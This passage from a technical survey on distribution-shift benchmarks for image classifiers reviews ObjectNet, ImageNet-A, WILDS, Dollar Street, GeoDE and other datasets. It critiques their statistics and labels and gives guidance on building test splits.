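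Each worker received a short description of an object, usually with no picture, to avoid influencing which chair or teapot they picked. The worker's phone showed an animation of a rectangular block with labelled faces turning into the required position. The block then appeared over the camera view, and the worker lined the object up with it. Workers could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

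The team collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many workers had cheated by photographing a screen, and these photos made up 23% of the images. The team removed them, along with images from places where many workers shared the same rooms, images with the wrong background and a few that showed faces or private information. The finished set covers 313 classes, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. It has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to train a model.

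Barbu and colleagues tested six networks released between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet images right. Its accuracy was 60% to 80% for classes such as plungers and safety pins, and under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. The team then retrained the network's last layer on 64 images per class, about half the dataset, making a one-time exception to their own licence, which forbids training on ObjectNet. Accuracy rose only to 50%, so a few more such examples would evidently not solve the problem, at least with the earlier layers fixed.

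The breakdown by condition is less convincing. Within each class, the team sorted the rooms from best to worst by the ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the sorted results over classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points. The same procedure gave 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle. Barbu and colleagues argue that the results would be fairly uniform if these conditions made no difference to the network. But sorting produces a gap even from random variation. The shared classes have about 164 images each, or 41 per room. If the network labels 29% correctly whatever the room, the standard error for one room is 7.1 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst of four rooms is about 2.06 times that:

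$$2.06 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.146$$

Chance alone could therefore produce nearly the whole 15-point gap in such a class. Chance produces a smaller gap in classes where accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, so the room may still matter, but the published figure doesn't show how much. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not depend on the sorting.

### The dispute over clutter and labels

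Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet mixes two tasks. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, whereas an ObjectNet photograph may also show a table, a lamp and the worker's hand. A network that outputs "lamp" is marked wrong even though the lamp is in the photograph. Barbu and colleagues, however, had described the objects as well centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered.

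To measure the effect, Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own results on the full images. The gain over the figures Barbu's team had published was only 10 to 15 points, possibly because Borji didn't use their test-time processing. Some classes improved much more, such as bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

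Part of this gain might come from matching the closer framing of ImageNet photographs. Borji therefore fine-tuned three ResNet-18 networks on ten classes from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects. One trained on whole images, one on images cropped to a box around the object, and one on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. He tested each on images of the same kind, and they scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% respectively. With only 300 test images, the difference between boxes and cut-outs could easily be chance, but the gain from removing most of the scene is larger than the likely sampling error. Surroundings can apparently lower a network's accuracy even when it has trained on images with similar surroundings.

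While drawing the boxes, Borji also found images with wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and groups of classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. He had trouble recognising some objects. He gives examples but does not report how often the labels are wrong.

Barbu's team had told its checkers to reject only clear violations, because stricter checking would have favoured pictures that are easy for people. They defended the remaining labels by arguing that workers tended to do the task either almost perfectly or almost entirely wrong, so a hard picture from a reliable worker probably shows the right object. Seven people in a preliminary test were around 95% accurate. Borji points out that they named the objects in a scene, which is a different task from recognising an isolated object.

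The two sides disagree more about the measurement than about the conclusion. Borji estimated that even if the boxes gave a 30-point gain, the most he thought plausible, a gap of at least 15 points from ImageNet would remain. He still recommends ObjectNet as a hard test.

### Backgrounds and framing in ImageNet-A

The same objection applies to ImageNet-A. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that its images are hard in large part because their backgrounds are large, cluttered or unusual. They tested object detection models, which locate objects as well as naming them, and found that these did much better than classifiers built on the same underlying networks. A detection model based on EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, reached 53.95% accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the boxes, drawn by people, that detection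 models usually learn from. Li and colleagues also cropped the ImageNet-A objects by hand to make ImageNet-A-Plus, a test set with much less background.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested framing more systematically without changing the classifiers. They resized each image to 36 scales and took a crop of 224 by 224 pixels around each of nine points, giving 324 versions. Large scales zoom in on part of the picture, while small scales shrink the whole picture and surround it with black. They counted an image as correct if the classifier got at least one version right. The table gives the results on ImageNet-A, including those for 36 versions that worked especially well.

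| Network | Standard crop | Best of 36 versions | Best of 324 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.37% | 42.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |
| Random baseline given by Taesiri and colleagues | – | 18% | 100% |

A rise from 0.21% to 66.68% looks like proof that the ResNet-50 could recognise most of these objects all along. But the procedure uses an *oracle*: it consults the correct label to decide which crop counts. With 324 attempts and only 200 classes, a program could answer "class 1" for the first crop, "class 2" for the second and so on, and score 100% without looking at any picture. The random baseline of 100% assumes guesses that never repeat in this way. If each guess were independent, the expected score would be

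$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

which is still higher than the ResNet-50's result. This doesn't mean that the network is worse than guessing in any useful sense. Its answers for similar crops tend to repeat, so 324 crops give it far fewer than 324 separate chances. Random guessing is just a poor yardstick when the number of attempts exceeds the number of classes.

The result for 36 versions is better evidence, because random guessing would reach at most 18% and the ResNet-50 reached 55.68%. The team used the labels to find the 36 versions that covered the most images, which favours the network somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For many ImageNet-A images, the ResNet-50 probably has features that can identify the object in a suitable crop. The oracle result does not show that the network could find that crop by itself, or choose the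 correct one among its conflicting answers.

The failures under the oracle are easier to interpret. The ResNet-50 got a third of the ImageNet-A images wrong in all 324 versions, compared with about 3% of ordinary ImageNet images, even though ImageNet has five times as many classes. Poor framing of the kinds these crops can correct therefore does not fully explain the errors.

Taesiri and colleagues also tried methods that don't use the image labels. Enlarging every picture and cropping its centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, and the vision transformer reached 24.69%. This works because ImageNet-A has a strong centre bias. When the oracle was restricted to one of the nine positions at a time, accuracy was up to about 25 points higher at the centre than elsewhere. ObjectNet has a similar bias, but ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-R have much smaller ones. Zooming to the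 centre doesn't help every model, and it made CLIP worse.

A more adaptive method, MEMO, gained less. It adjusts a network's weights for each test image so that its predictions on 16 altered versions of the image become more confident and consistent. When the team used random zoomed-in crops as the altered versions, MEMO raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 0.00% to only 1.31%, and that of a ResNet-50 with stronger training from 7.97% to 13.61%.

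The filtering procedure may have favoured badly framed images. It removed pictures in which the ResNet-50 filters could recognise an object at ordinary scale, so pictures with a small object in a busy scene were more likely to remain. The failures are still real, because a classifier in use has to cope with the photographer's framing, and a person can look more closely at part of a picture without being told where to look. But a higher score on ImageNet-A may come from better framing or higher input resolution rather than better recognition of unusual objects. Testers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the resizing and cropping the same when they compare models, and by repeating the comparison on crops around the object.

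### Filtering again after the zoom

Taesiri and colleagues used the 324 versions to make a harder test set, ImageNet-Hard. They collected images from seven existing test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and kept those that CLIP got wrong in every version. Some of the images had artificial fog, snow or other corruptions, so the set mixes natural and synthetic shifts.

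The first pass produced 13,925 images. The team removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black picture labeled "great white shark", another 2,280 after students checked doubtful labels, and 370 from classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". This left 10,980 images. More than a fifth had been removed, which illustrates how strongly selecting images that classifiers get wrong also selects mislabeled ones.

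CLIP scored 1.86% on the resulting dataset, but the way the dataset was built made a low score almost certain. EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network that takes images of 800 by 800 pixels, achieved the best score in the 2023 tests, 39.00%. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still faulty, so even a classifier that recognised every object might score only about 85%.

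## Testing changes of collection year and camera

Renditions and hard photographs differ from a classifier's training pictures in many ways at once. To test whether a classifier will keep working after a change of camera, or after two more years of use, the tester needs to change the camera or the year and as little else as possible. The usual method relies on metadata, such as the date, location and device recorded with each picture. The tester trains the classifier on pictures that match on every recorded attribute, then builds each shifted test set by changing one attribute and keeping the others the same.

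### Shopfronts from Google Street View

Hendrycks and colleagues used this method to build StreetView StoreFronts. An object detection model cropped storefronts from Google's street-level photographs. Machine learning models and human annotators then labeled each crop using the business's Google Maps listing. The team merged business types that look alike, such as drugstores and pharmacies. The final 20 classes include bakeries, car washes, dentists and gas stations.

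The 200,000 training images were all taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a "new" camera system. The ID test set has 10,000 more images taken under the same conditions, and four other test sets each change one attribute. The table gives the error rates of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

| Test set | What differs from the training set | Error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
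| In-distribution | nothing recorded | 27.2% | – |
| 2017 | year | 27.7% | 0.5 |
| 2018 | year | 28.3% | 1.1 |
| Old camera | camera system | 28.6% | 1.4 |
| France | country | 56.7% | 29.5 |

The change of country doubled the error, while the other changes had little effect on it. With 10,000 independent images per set, the difference between two error rates near 27% has a 95% margin of about 1.2 points. The rises for the two years fall inside that margin, and the rise for the old camera is just outside it. Error was also higher for 2018 than for 2017, although 2018 is closer to the training year. Hendrycks's team inspected the images and found no obvious, consistent sign of the year or the camera, whereas French shopfronts looked noticeably different.

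A retention rule let the team keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, so they compared a few ways of altering the training images and did not test larger models or pretraining. The rule also makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the test on the same pictures. The paper's appendix calls the shifted camera set "new", while the main text and results call it "old". The appendix also lists 8,195 images for that set and 9,788 for France, while the main text gives 10,000 for each. The "new" label is probably a mistake, and the smaller counts barely change the margins.

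These results cover a narrow range of conditions. One company took all the pictures for one purpose, at most two years apart. The test also runs backwards in time, from 2019 to 2017, whereas a classifier in use receives pictures taken after its training. A one-point effect here is therefore weak evidence about a wildlife camera in a new forest or a model that is ten years old.

### Clothes at other sizes, angles and zooms

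People can use the same camera in different ways. Hendrycks's team built DeepFashion Remixed from DeepFashion2, an existing dataset of clothing photographs with metadata on how each garment appears. In the 48,000 training images, the garments take up a medium share of the picture, are partly hidden (medium occlusion), and are seen from the side or back without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these attributes.

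A picture can show several of the 13 types of garment, so top-1 accuracy does not fit the task. The team used *mean average precision* (mAP) instead. For each type, the tester ranks all the pictures by the network's score for it. If $n_c$ pictures contain garment type $c$, and the $i$-th of them appears at rank $r_i$, the average precision is

$$\text{AP}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

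Suppose two of five pictures contain skirts, and the network ranks them first and third. The average precision for skirts is then (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 83.3%. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all garment types, and higher is better.

The ResNet-50 had an mAP of 77.6 on the ID test set and 55.1 on average over the eight shifted sets.

| Attribute | Value in training | mAP after the change |
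|---|---|---|
| Size in the picture | medium | 39.4 small, 73.0 large |
| Occlusion | medium | 51.5 slight or none, 41.2 heavy |
| Viewpoint | side or back | 63.2 front, 50.5 not worn |
| Zoom | none | 48.7 medium, 73.3 large |

The paper's results table labels the 63.2 as "side/back", but that is the training viewpoint. The main text and appendix both describe this test set as frontal.

Some of the drops are expected, since a small or mostly hidden coat gives a network less information. But it is odd that garments with little or nothing hidden scored 26 points lower than half-hidden ones, and that medium zoom lowered scores far more than large zoom. The network may have adapted very closely to its training conditions, but these results may also come from the metric, because mAP depends on how common each garment is in the test set. For example, a network might find 80% of skirts and wrongly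 flag 10% of other pictures. Among 1,000 pictures with 200 skirts, it flags 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, a precision of 67%. If only 50 of the 1,000 show skirts, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, and precision falls to 30%, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same.

Some of the test sets may also be too small for precise results. The appendix lists only eight sizes for the nine test sets, ranging from 480 to 42,640 pictures, so it is unclear which set has 480. The average drop of 22.5 points is still much larger than any effect of year or camera on the shopfronts, and users change how they hold and zoom a camera every day.

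### What to compare a drop with

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in *WILDS* with shifts from real applications, including satellite pictures from later years and photographs from new wildlife cameras. They chose all ten because the shifts caused large drops in performance, so the results show that such shifts can do serious damage but not how often they do. An appendix covers five other datasets whose shifts did not reduce performance, including one on recognising objects for self-driving cars in different locations.

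Koh's team also explain that the usual comparison, between held-out data from the old conditions and data from the new ones, can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new pictures may be harder for any network. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are harder to pick out even for a network trained in those regions.

Ideally the tester would train a second network entirely on data from the new conditions and run both networks on the same new pictures. This requires as many labelled pictures from the new conditions as from the old, which testers rarely have. Koh and colleagues therefore often used a *mixed-to-test* comparison, in which they replaced part of the training set with data from the new conditions, kept its size about the same, and tested on the remaining new data. If the network trained on the mixture does well, the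 new pictures are not too hard, and the original network's lower score is due to the shift. The mixed network has to fit both conditions at once, so this method may understate the drop caused by the shift.

### Satellite images and yearbook portraits

The difference matters for FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. Images from the years between are reserved for validation, when developers choose settings such as the learning rate. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), a paper on a training method, lists 76,863 training images, 19,915 validation images and 22,108 test images. Koh's team scored each network on the world region where it did worst.

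A network trained on the early years scored 57.4% on held-out pictures from those years and 32.8% on the later ones, an apparent drop of 24.6 points. In the mixed-to-test comparison, a network trained on both periods scored 48.6% on the later pictures, 16.3 points more than one trained only on the early period (32.3%). About a third of the apparent drop may therefore have come from the later pictures being harder, rather than from training only on early ones.

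Worst-region accuracy combines the change of year with differences between regions, so even the 16.3 points do not measure the effect of time on a typical picture. In one test on the later years, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) used the same satellite images in *Wild-Time* but averaged over regions. They trained on 2002 to 2015 and tested on 2016 and 2017, which also removed the three-year gap. Accuracy fell 4 points, from 58.1% to 54.1%.

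Accuracy differed greatly between the two test years in that average. It was 46.0% in the worse year. Yao and colleagues weight the two years equally in their average, so accuracy in the other year must have been about 62%, higher than on the ID data. They report that accuracy was higher closer to the training period, so the worse year must be 2017. A change in which places or building types entered the collection seems a more likely cause than a change in land use, which did not change that much around the world in twelve months. A tester could check for a change in the collection by comparing the mix of classes and regions in the two years.

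Wild-Time also includes a much longer shift in its Yearbook dataset, which has 33,431 portraits of American high-school students from 1930 to 2013, reduced to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. The task is to predict the student's recorded gender. Networks trained on portraits from before 1970 were 98.0% accurate on held-out portraits from that period, but 79.5% accurate on later ones and 63.1% in the worst year. Yao and colleagues attribute the shift to changing fashion, social norms and demographics. Accuracy was higher in 1991–1996 than in 1981–1986, so a test on portraits from only the early 1980s would have underestimated accuracy in 1991–1996.

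Like Koh's team, Yao and colleagues required a substantial drop in performance before they accepted a dataset. They also preferred gradual shifts to sudden ones. Their main test trains on data from before a single cut-off date and tests on data from after it. A second version moves the cut-off forward in steps, updating the network at each one and testing it on the next few periods. This rolling test is closer to practice for an organisation that retrains every year, while the single cut-off suits a model that nobody will update.

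### Ageing in image-text models

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has been exposed to many styles and cameras, but its training data still end at some date. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this cutoff in *TiC-CLIP* by attaching dates to 12.7 billion image-text pairs from the web, covering 2014 to 2022. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with similar models from the open-source OpenCLIP project, trained on data up to 2022.

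On a retrieval task, matching images with their captions, OpenAI's models scored about 8% lower than the newer ones on pairs from 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's models also did worse on these pairs than on ones from 2014 to 2016, while the newer models did about equally well on both. The comparison between periods matters because the two groups' training data also differed in other ways, any of which could have caused a gap in a single period. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19, a subject that barely existed when OpenAI's data collection ended.

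The older models fell behind much less in classification. Garg's team collected web images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, and on these the older models trailed the newer ones by only about 1% on average, though the gap was about 4% for motor vehicles. Most ImageNet classes, such as animals and fruit, look the same from year to year, but car makers bring out new designs, and "mask" came to mean a surgical mask more often than a carnival one. Newer images also showed fewer objects centred on a white background. On image-caption pairs from Flickr, the older and newer models were similarly robust even in retrieval.

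On the usual ImageNet-based robustness tests, OpenAI's models scored slightly higher than the newer ones. Those test sets are several years old, so they cannot be used to detect that a model is out of date. The dates also need caution because they record when a web crawler first found a picture, which may be years after it was taken.

### New cameras in new places

The camera effect is larger on iWildCam, the WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs, than on shopfronts. iWildCam contains 203,029 images from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each image has one of 182 labels, including "empty" for the roughly one-third that show no animal. Koh and colleagues split the dataset by camera, randomly assigning 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. For the ID test, they held back images that the training cameras had taken on different days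 from the training images.

Their main score is *macro F1*. The F1 score for a species combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro version averages F1 over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. A ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the training cameras, gave these results:

| Images | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 47.0 | 75.7% |
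| 48 new cameras (test) | 31.0 | 71.6% |
| 32 new cameras (validation) | 37.4 | 62.7% |

On the test cameras, macro F1 fell by 16 points and accuracy by only 4, which suggests that much of the loss was on rarer species. Accuracy also differs by 9 points between the two groups of new cameras, although cameras were assigned to the groups at random. Koh's team attributed this partly to the share of empty pictures, which was smaller at the validation cameras. A test on one small group of new cameras could easily have given a very different estimate.

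The camera model is probably a minor part of this shift. Each camera trap stays in one spot, so images from a new camera differ in background, vegetation, light, viewing angle and mix of animals. If one trap mostly records impalas, a classifier can learn to predict "impala" from the clearing in front of it. Koh and colleagues think this kind of overfitting may explain the drop.

Several things also change at once between hospitals. Camelyon17-WILDS has about 450,000 patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to detect whether the centre of a patch contains tumour, and half the patches do, so guessing would score 50%. Koh's team trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on patches from three of the hospitals. It was 93.2% accurate on other patches from the same slides, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth,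 which the team had chosen for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

When the team moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so accuracy had been low not only because the slides were harder. Earlier research on these slides identified staining, the dyeing of tissue before microscopy, as the main difference between the hospitals. Scanners and patients can differ too, and the dataset provides no way to separate these effects.

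Accuracy also varied between training runs. Over ten runs that differed only in their random seed, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and the runs that scored well at the fourth hospital did not reliably do well at the fifth. Testing a single network at a single new hospital could therefore have led someone to conclude that the shift was mild or that it was severe.

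VizWiz-Classification changes the photographer as well as the camera. It consists of pictures taken by blind people, who cannot check the framing or focus on a screen. A classifier might get such a picture wrong because of blur, an unusual angle or an object that is half outside the frame, so the set is better for judging a classifier meant for blind users than for isolating the effect of the camera.

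### One scene, many camera settings

To isolate the camera's effect, researchers need to photograph the same scene repeatedly. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) did this for ImageNet-ES in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They put a camera and a large screen in a completely dark room with two ceiling lamps and displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. They photographed each picture at many settings of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture (the size of the opening that lets light in).

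Half of the pictures form the test set. The team photographed each of these with the lamps on and off, five times with automatic exposure and once for each of 27 combinations of manual settings:

$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times (5 + 27) = 64{,}000$$

The validation half uses 64 manual combinations and so has 138,000 photographs. Objects, backgrounds and framing stay fixed throughout, unlike in iWildCam and Camelyon17.

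The automatic-exposure photographs are a better guide to ordinary use, though, than an average over the manual settings, which is a stress test. Between the darkest and brightest manual combinations, shutter speed changes the exposure 250-fold, aperture about 10-fold and ISO 64-fold, or roughly 160,000-fold together. Baek's team note that some of the photographs lose the features a classifier would need, and no classifier can be expected to label a nearly black picture.

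The manual settings also make it possible to address the problem by adjusting the camera instead of the network. Baek and colleagues found that, with well-chosen settings, EfficientNet could perform about as well as much heavier transformer models. The best settings for a network were not always the ones that looked best to people. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that please people, so an engineer who controls the camera could test a few other settings before switching to a larger model.

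A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it would affect a solid object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which addresses this problem. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it has 192,000 test photographs of printed pictures, taken under six lighting conditions. Prints depend on the room's light as real objects do, but they are flat, so shadows and depth of field still differ from those of a solid object.

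### Building a split from one's own data

The tester should first count the pictures for every combination of class, camera, place and period. The counts will often show that no split isolates the effect of one factor. If one camera took all the night pictures, for example, no choice of test set can separate the effect of the camera from that of darkness, and the tester has to collect more pictures or report the result as the effect of both.

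Related pictures should stay on the same side of the split. A camera trap takes several nearly identical frames in a burst, and if some of them land in the training set and others in the ID test set, the ID score will be too high and the drop will look larger than it is. Koh's team kept each burst whole for this reason. Patches from one slide and repeated views of one building should also be kept together.

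The class mix needs attention because it can create a drop by itself. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of pharmacies and 50% of gyms correctly, whatever the camera. If 80% of the old camera's pictures show pharmacies and the rest show gyms, accuracy is 82%. If the new camera's pictures are evenly divided, accuracy is 70%. The remedy is to calculate accuracy for each class on the new pictures, $a_c$, and weight it by the share $\pi_c$ of that class in the ID test set:

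$$\text{matched accuracy} = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

Here the matched accuracy is 82% for both cameras, which correctly shows no camera effect. For a score such as mAP, where reweighting is harder, the tester can remove pictures until each class makes up the same share of both cameras' pictures.

Other confounders depend on which attribute the tester wants to change:

| Planned change | What may change with it | A way to check |
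|---|---|---|
| Camera | place, background, viewing angle, share of empty pictures | photograph the same scenes with both cameras |
| Year | places covered, class mix, source of the pictures | compare the same places and months in each year |
| Hospital | staining, scanner, patients | scan some of the same slides on both machines |
| Photographer | framing, blur, choice of object | crop to the object and test again |

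Dates and labels are both worth checking separately. A stored date may be when the photo was taken, when it was uploaded or when a web crawler first visited it. Some ecologists give every frame in a burst the same species label, including frames taken after the animal has left, while others label each frame separately. If two sites follow different rules, a classifier will appear to get worse between them without making any new kind of mistake.

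The size of the test set determines the smallest effect a tester can detect. When error is near 27%, reducing the margin of error on a difference between two sets to one percentage point takes about 15,000 independent pictures in each. Pictures from the same camera are not independent, so 40,000 images from four cameras provide less information about new cameras than 40,000 independent pictures would. The spread of scores across cameras gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much of that spread comes from the network.

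Finally, if labelled pictures from the new condition are available, the tester should move some into the training set in place of old ones and run the mixed-to-test comparison. The pictures used to choose a model's settings should come from a different new camera or year than those used for the final score. Otherwise the tester tunes the model to the shift the test is supposed to measure.

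## Testing across countries and household incomes

French shopfronts raised the error of a North American classifier much more than an older camera did, probably because the shops themselves can differ between countries, whereas a change of camera affects only the image. Objects of the same class can have different designs, such as a single-burner stove and a built-in range. They can also have different surroundings, such as toothbrushes in a home without a bathroom. Some classes are more common in one place, as baseball stadiums are in the United States. People also use the same word for different things, which is the awkward case for a tester because it can change which label is correct.

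### Where the training pictures come from

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, identified the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million web photographs in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe, while China supplied 1% and India 2%. In the full ImageNet collection, about 45% of the pictures they could locate came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The pictures with a known location may not be a random sample, but correcting for any plausible sampling error would still leave China and India far below their shares of the world's population.

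To find out whether this imbalance matters, the team asked people in Hyderabad to search the web for pictures of, for example, bridegrooms from a community they identified with. A network trained on ImageNet tended to label these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. A network trained on Open Images also gave the correct class a much lower probability on these pictures than on its standard test pictures. Shankar and colleagues point out that web search relies partly on image classifiers, so the results may have left out pictures that classifiers cannot recognise at all. If so, the test understates the problem.

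### Household photographs by income

Dollar Street, created by Anna Rosling Rönnlund at Gapminder, is a collection of photographs of everyday items in homes around the world, gathered without web search. It records each household's country and monthly income. According to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022), the "income" is an estimate of consumption. The Dollar Street team chose consumption because saving and borrowing keep it steadier than income, which makes it a better guide to long-term living standards.

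In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested the commercial recognition services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a ResNet-101 trained on public data, on 20,455 of these photographs. The photographs covered 117 classes and were taken in 264 homes in 54 countries. Because the services return free-form labels, human annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the Dollar Street class.

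Accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those from households with incomes above $3,500, and all six systems showed this pattern. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For example, all six systems included "food" among their top labels for a bar of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month.

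These results are less precise than the number of pictures suggests. Each income bracket contains about 2,370 pictures, but these come from only about 30 homes if the homes are spread evenly across brackets. A few unusual homes could therefore change a bracket's score. The agreement between the six systems doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all six were tested on pictures from the same homes.

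### Income, country and the meaning of a label

Poor households in Dollar Street are mostly in poor countries, so an accuracy gap between income levels might actually be a gap between countries. DeVries and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on the 2,221 photographs from India, the country with the most pictures. Accuracy was still correlated with income, so country cannot be the whole explanation, although each Indian income bracket had only about 200 pictures. To find out whether country also matters when income is held fixed, a tester would have to compare homes with similar incomes in different countries.

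The other main objection is that Dollar Street sometimes labels an item by what the household uses it for. Its "refrigerator" category, for example, includes pots and pans that poorer families use to keep things cool, so a classifier that reasonably answers "pot" is marked wrong. The annotators could have accepted such answers, but they all lived in the United States. After looking through examples, DeVries and colleagues thought that this had very little effect.

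*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) makes it possible to measure the effect of naming. It relabelled Dollar Street with the standard name of the object in each picture and a description of the item's function, written by the language model GPT-4o. A straw mat that Dollar Street files under "bed" now also has the labels "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". A tester can calculate the income gap once with the original labels and again accepting the standard names as well. If the gap nearly disappears the second time, the classifier mostly recognised the objects but gave them different names from Dollar Street's. Which score matters depends on the product. "Straw mat" is the right answer for someone who photographs the mat to find out what it is, but "bed" is more useful for a robot that has to find where people sleep.

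Differences in naming cannot explain every error. Nobody in the Nepalese home would have called the soap food, and people in India would also have called the bridegrooms bridegrooms, in their own languages.

### Photographs made on request

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled the labels and the photography by commissioning the pictures. They paid more than 4,500 workers in six world regions to photograph objects from 40 classes, and collected 61,940 images. They asked workers for new, well-lit pictures of a single unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Staff then checked every image. Each picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time.

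Definitions still caused trouble. The team received too few stoves until they explained that the word covered "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction."

They tested a CLIP model by zero-shot classification and a network whose last layer they had trained on ImageNet pictures of matching classes. The table gives accuracy by region.

| Model | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
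|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained | 69.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| CLIP | 85.8% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

Both models were about 7 percentage points more accurate on European pictures than on African ones, but the relative gap in errors was larger for CLIP. CLIP made 50% more errors on African pictures than on European ones (21.3% against 14.2%), while the ImageNet-trained network made 24% more (37.3% against 30.1%).

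Recognition of some objects varied between regions far more than the average. CLIP recognised 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. To see how much variation chance would produce, the team repeatedly divided each object's pictures into six random groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst region lay outside the 95% range for the random groups. Because each object has six regions, chance alone could put perhaps a quarter of the objects outside such a range. The team's stricter test, in which 21 objects lay outside a 99.9% range, is more convincing.

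GeoDE's instructions exclude dark rooms and half-hidden objects, which probably makes its gaps smaller than those in ordinary use. The dataset also does not record income, and its workers needed a phone and an account with a data-collection company. Most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. None of the main contributing countries is in South Asia, and the "Americas" region covers Central and South America. A 7-point gap on GeoDE is therefore weak evidence about the poorest households, for which Dollar Street is the better test.

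### Separating objects, surroundings and class frequency

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, divided the geographic shift into parts. They treated an image $x$ of class $y$ as a foreground object $f$ on a background $b$, and assumed that the two are independent once the class is known:

$$P(x, y) = \underbrace{P(b \mid y)}_{\text{context}} \cdot \underbrace{P(f \mid y)}_{\text{design}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{prior}}$$

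A *context shift* is a change in backgrounds, a *design shift* is a change in the objects, and a *prior shift* is a change in how often each class occurs. The independence assumption is convenient but doubtful, because a wood-burning stove is more likely than an electric one to stand outdoors. The formula also has no term for naming, because it takes the label $y$ as given.

The team used geotagged Flickr photographs from the United States and Asia to build GeoPlaces, which has 205 scene classes, and GeoImNet, which has 600 object classes. They trained one ResNet-50 on each region's pictures. They then made a balanced version of each dataset, with about 200 to 300 pictures per class, to remove the prior shift.

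| | GeoPlaces | GeoImNet |
|---|---|---|
| US-trained, tested on US | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| US-trained, tested on Asia | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Asia-trained, tested on Asia | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| US–Asia gap of the US-trained network | 20.1 points | 19.4 points |
| The same gap after balancing classes | 12.9 points | 15.4 points |

The paper gives exactly the same US accuracy, 56.35%, for both datasets, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

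A network trained on fewer than half as many pictures, all from Asia, labelled 60.4% of the Asian object pictures correctly, so those pictures were not harder in themselves. For scenes, the Asia-trained network did only 13.4 points better than the US-trained one, so part of the 20-point gap may come from harder pictures, although the Asian training labels were also less reliable.

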